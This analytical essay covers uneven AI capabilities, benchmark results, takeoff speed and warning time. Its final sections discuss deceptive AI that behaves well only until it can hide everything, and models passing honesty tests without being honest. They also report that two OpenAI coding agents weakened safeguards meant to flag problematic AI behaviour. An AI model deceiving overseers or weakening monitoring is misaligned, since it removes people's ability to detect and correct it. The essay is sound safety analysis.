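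*AutoformBench* (2026) provides more direct evidence, though only for one field. Its 341 tasks require a model to express advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. All nine models solved the same 129 tasks and failed the same 59. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs of models, the stronger model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the weaker one solved, and in the median pair it missed only two of them. In number theory, GPT-6 Astra solved 18 of 24 tasks, the next best model solved eight, and no other model solved any that Astra missed. The models seem to gain abilities in much the same order, though some have progressed further than others.

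It would be a mistake to conclude that AI abilities are therefore even. Consider three invented models, with scores in human standard deviations above or below the average person:

| Model | Mathematics | Vision | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Middle | +2 | −3 | 5 |
| Late | +4 | −2 | 6 |

Across the three models, the mathematics and vision scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation in them. Yet each model is more jagged than the last, because mathematics improves twice as fast as vision. Jaggedness depends on how each model compares with people, while the correlation depends only on how the models compare with one another. Subtracting ten points from every model's vision score would therefore make all three far more jagged without changing the correlation.

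The general factor suggests that the next model will be better at nearly everything, which counts against Hanson's picture of separate tools that improve piecemeal. It also suggests that rival models will share the same weak spots, so buying a second model from another company may not fill the gaps left by the first.

### Learning new games

François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so a high score may reflect only how much practice the system has had. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns something new.

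ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is the latest attempt to test this. It puts a system into a simple turn-based game without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the aim and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. This looked like one of the clearest remaining gaps between AI and people.

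The gap on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark closed within months. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score, because the model had already solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

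ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In a setup that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December, also with its reasoning preserved.

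Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the near-perfect result to OpenAI's test setup (the "harness"). That seems only partly right, because the setup contained no solutions to the games, and a person playing them would naturally remember their own earlier thoughts. Even 62.7% is far above what any model scored in the spring. The episode does show that an apparent gap in a model's abilities can come partly from the setup around it, and engineers can close that kind of gap very quickly.

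Developers other than OpenAI also made progress. The winning score in the competition on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 91.25% in 2026, up from 24.03% the year before, with programs that run offline and that anyone can inspect. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

By Chollet's own standard this is a large step, because the games were new and the model learned them in few moves. But counting moves leaves out the enormous amount of training the model had already received. Remembering a game the next day, which the test does not require, is also closer to the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

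### Whether the unevenness will last

Toner thinks AI may keep getting better while staying bad at some important things. She accepts that it may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, and that it could be very disruptive before then. Her claim is about the order in which abilities arrive, how far apart they arrive, and how heavily people can use each one. She thinks many forecasters extend a trend to its end point and ignore what happens on the way.

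One group she disagrees with expects a "drop-in remote worker", a system that can take over any remote job without the employer changing how the work is organised. Another expects AI to automate AI research and then use that research to fix whatever AI is still bad at. A better learning method could have the same effect. A system that could pick up new skills as readily as a person would not need separate training for each one, and it could learn the grants office's portals by working there.

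The results from late 2026 partly support each side. The ARC games are the best evidence so far that AI can learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently, and text puzzles that once separated people from models no longer do. The vision results support Toner's view. Two years after models failed to count crossing lines, the best models still go wrong most often on simple visual questions, despite heavy investment and quick ways of checking the answers. Automated researchers would probably close the measurable gaps first, because they too need some way to tell whether a change has helped.

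The benchmarks also leave out most of what Toner was worried about. None of them tests AI against an opponent, in a machine shop, or in an office where the written guidance is wrong. They therefore provide little evidence about the gaps that will matter most for jobs, and they probably make AI abilities look more even than an employer would find them.

The gap between an AI system's best and worst abilities can persist even when all of them are improving. In 2025, the evaluation group METR compared time horizons across different kinds of work. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were far shorter than those for software and mathematics, but they were growing at a broadly similar pace. If one horizon is 64 times shorter than another and both double every six months, the shorter one is six doublings behind. It will reach any given length three years after the longer one does,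 and will still be 64 times shorter than the longer one then. The weaker ability can catch up only if it improves faster than the stronger one or the stronger one runs into a limit.

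## What each view implies for takeoff speed and warning time

The speed of takeoff may depend mostly on which abilities reach human level early. People usually overlook this, and expect a fast takeoff with little warning if abilities arrive all at once, or gradual change that everyone can watch if they arrive unevenly.

People define "fast" and "slow" takeoff differently. AI Impacts lists Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Many people who now argue for a "slow" takeoff expect it to last a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

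### Christiano's test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual change in a 2018 essay. He argued that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build very powerful AI. If the incredibly powerful kind could double world output in a year, the very powerful kind might raise it by 50%, and it would probably come years earlier. Christiano expects AI's usefulness to improve fairly steadily because developers are trying to make it useful.

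Christiano also proposed an economic test, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth in modern history. AI Impacts looked for past growth that would fail a test of this form, and the candidates it found date from thousands of years ago, including the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC.

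Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He granted that there would be precursors, but argued that one with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the impact. His main example was again the gap between apes and people, which Christiano discounts for the same reason AI Impacts does. Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI out of most of the economy. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if nearly all the delay comes afterwards.

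The point about adoption is a better objection to Christiano's test than to the view that progress will be gradual. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* notes that AI could grow steadily and still have no major effect on the economy until it was close to transforming it. Suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 while AI's output starts at 0.2 and quadruples every year. Total output each year is then about 100.2, 100.8, 103, 113, 151 and 305. It doubles in the final year after rising by only about half over the previous four, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff even though AI's growth rate never changed. If AI's output had multiplied by 2.5 each year instead, the test would have counted the takeoff as slow.

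World output is therefore a poor early warning sign. In this example, AI's own output would have given clear signals for five years, but world output would have shown little until the last two.

### Why the last tasks matter

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model of gradual takeoff. In the model, AI automates a growing share of tasks, including tasks in AI research, which speeds up its own development. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected AI to far surpass people within another year. These estimates describe what AI would be able to do, and employers might take longer to use it.

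The last stage is short because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Davidson gives a rough calculation:

1. About 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work.
2. By the time AI can do all of this work, the easy ideas will be gone, so a doubling might take 100 times as much, or 4 million researcher-years.
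3. A developer that can train such a system could use a tenth of the same computing power to run 100 million copies.
4. If the copies could all work in parallel, they would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks.

Step 4 is the weak one. Researchers have to wait for experiments, and experiments need chips, which factories cannot produce any faster because more researchers want them. Economists describe this kind of limit with a task model, in which output depends on many tasks and an abundance of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another:

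Y = [average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, xᵢ is the amount of task i done, and ρ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. When ρ is negative, the scarcest tasks limit output. Suppose AI does a share s of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and people spread their work over the rest. Output then rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(1/ρ − 1).

| Share of tasks automated | Gain if tasks are needed in fixed proportions | Gain if ρ = −0.5 |
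| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Davidson used −0.5. The larger gains are unrealistic because no one has unlimited computing power, but the pattern is still useful. Under fixed proportions, automating the first half of the tasks helps only modestly, and most of the gain comes from the last few. So if the share of tasks that AI can do rises steadily, growth could be slow for years and then very fast. If AI can never do some tasks, growth stays limited.

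Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from broad automation rather than from research. They held that research and development accounts for only a modest part of economic growth, and that a researcher's job requires so many abilities that AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs. If so, the public would see AI transform ordinary work before, or at the same time as, any explosion in research.

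Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes something closer to AI reaching human level in many domains at once, but he still expects limits on how fast it could make progress. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Its experiments would still have to wait for cells and animals to grow, it would lack some of the data it needed, and it would have to obey clinical-trial rules and the laws of physics. He guessed that it might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That tenfold speed-up would still leave people years to respond.

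Evidence from ordinary work fits gradual change so far. In April 2026, the research group MIT FutureTech found that AI's performance had risen steadily across thousands of work tasks. Davidson's model also predicts a steady rise in average performance in the early years, so this finding does not rule out sudden change later.

### If AI automates AI research early

The main challenge to the usual pairing is that AI could speed up its own development without being good at everything. Much AI research is programming, and a computer can check many of the results, so the causes of jaggedness that hold AI back in a machine shop or a grants office matter less. In the five-ability example, if AI research needed only A, B and C, machines could take it over in year 4, six years before they would otherwise reach human level at E. They might then find a way to bring D and E to human level within months.

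Erdil and Barnett would say that research needs all five. The evidence from 2026 suggests that research needs some abilities AI still lacks, but that automating part of it can already matter a good deal.

METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on tasks that are mostly software are doubling about every 3.6 months, or rising roughly tenfold each year. The longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

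The trend in AI time horizons is better established than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold rise in the horizon is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so the early part of the trend is less useful for predicting the future than the later part.

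A system that can do three days of programming may still be unable to decide which programs are worth writing. AI does much worse on METR's newer tasks, which also test judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI has found similar unevenness in its own research. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour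 tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for all of the rise.

The tasks agents do less well limit how much they can speed up a team. Suppose a team splits its time equally between monitoring and serving code, and agents can do 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the serving code without taking up any of the team's time. People still have to do 48% of the work, so the team can go only about twice as fast. Even if agents did all the monitoring, the team would go only about 2.7 times as fast. Real teams also spend time checking the agents' work, which would lower both figures.

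In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) treats such data as a reason to distrust the benchmarks. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google, while an extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models. When he compares the same models, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Part of the gap may come from assignments that nobody could finish as given, which would make an 80% success rate hard for anyone to reach, but I would not expect that to account for a 33-fold difference.

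The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

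Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of improvement. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so the speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

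If each gain in ability brings a further gain in speed, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But in the same calculation, a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress, which shows how much experiments already slow it down.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace as ideas get harder to find.

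### Four combinations

Arrival and takeoff speed are separate questions, and each combination gives a different kind of warning.

| Arrival | Takeoff | What would produce it | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once | Fast | A new method raises most abilities together, and the system easily improves itself | Days to months, perhaps visible only to the developer |
| At once | Slow | A new method raises most abilities together, but experiments, chips and laws hold the system back | Little before arrival, then years before the full effects |
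| Uneven | Fast | AI automates AI research while other abilities lag, then closes the gaps | Years of signs in programming and research, then perhaps months |
| Uneven | Slow | Tasks that AI does badly hold back research and the economy | Years for most abilities, though a dangerous one may come early |

AI could reach human level unevenly and still take off fast. The usual pairing leaves out this possibility, but the evidence from Anthropic makes it hard to dismiss. People would have plenty of warning in the sense that they could watch AI get better at research for years. They might still be unprepared, because a system that misreads pictures and cannot run an office would not seem close to overtaking them.

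Even an ability that people measure regularly can surprise them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest software time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low. The uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. METR's November figure of 27 hours came from harder tasks, so it does not settle whether the forecast was too low.

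### Dangerous abilities above the floor

An AI system's weakest abilities are a reasonable guide to when it can replace most workers, but a bad guide to when it can cause harm, because an attacker needs only the abilities that the attack requires. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although the best models still made mistakes on simple visual questions months later. A government or company that waits to worry about AI until its weakest abilities near human level could therefore have too little warning of harm.

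Safety tests need to track particular abilities, such as hacking, biological design and AI research, and the combinations that make them dangerous. A system's weakness in one ability offers some protection only if an attack requires that ability and no person or other program can supply it. For instance, poor image recognition does little to stop a system from breaking into computers through text commands.

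Yudkowsky raises a harder problem, which is that an AI system's behaviour could change abruptly even if its ability to deceive improved gradually. A system that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it misbehaving, but one that expects to hide everything might act very differently. The last warning before the change might therefore look like good behaviour. Tests that tempt a model to misbehave can help, but only if the model cannot tell it is being tested.

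Warning time also helps only if people use it. Yudkowsky pointed out that Covid came in fairly predictable waves, but governments did not respond by building many more vaccine factories.

### Whether alignment research will keep up

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If AI could automate it as quickly as other AI research, a fast takeoff would be less dangerous, because safety work would speed up too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives this as one reason for building an automated researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

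The difficulty is checking the work. Researchers can use a mathematics test to check whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, but an honesty test may give the same score to a model that has become honest and one that has learned to pass honesty tests. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward, and such a test may not provide one.

Some alignment work is easier to check, and AI will probably speed it up early. For example, agents can write monitoring software, search for inputs that make a model misbehave, or repeat an experiment on many models. But METR found models weak at the kind of judgment needed to decide whether a test measures the right thing or whether an argument for safety is sound. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

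Giving safety work to the systems it is meant to control is also risky. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. People caught this case, but subtler changes would be harder to spot if agents were writing most of the safety code.

Companies can put more people on the problem. OpenAI's measure of effort on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase among the research areas it tracked. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving from other work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. More effort does not guarantee that researchers will solve the problem.

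AI seems likely to automate the checkable parts of alignment research in time to help, but to automate the parts that need judgment only after it automates the research that makes models more capable. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, people who do alignment work at their old speed have one year to deal with what used to be two years of progress. Developers could give them more time by slowing down, and for now people still make that decision. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.
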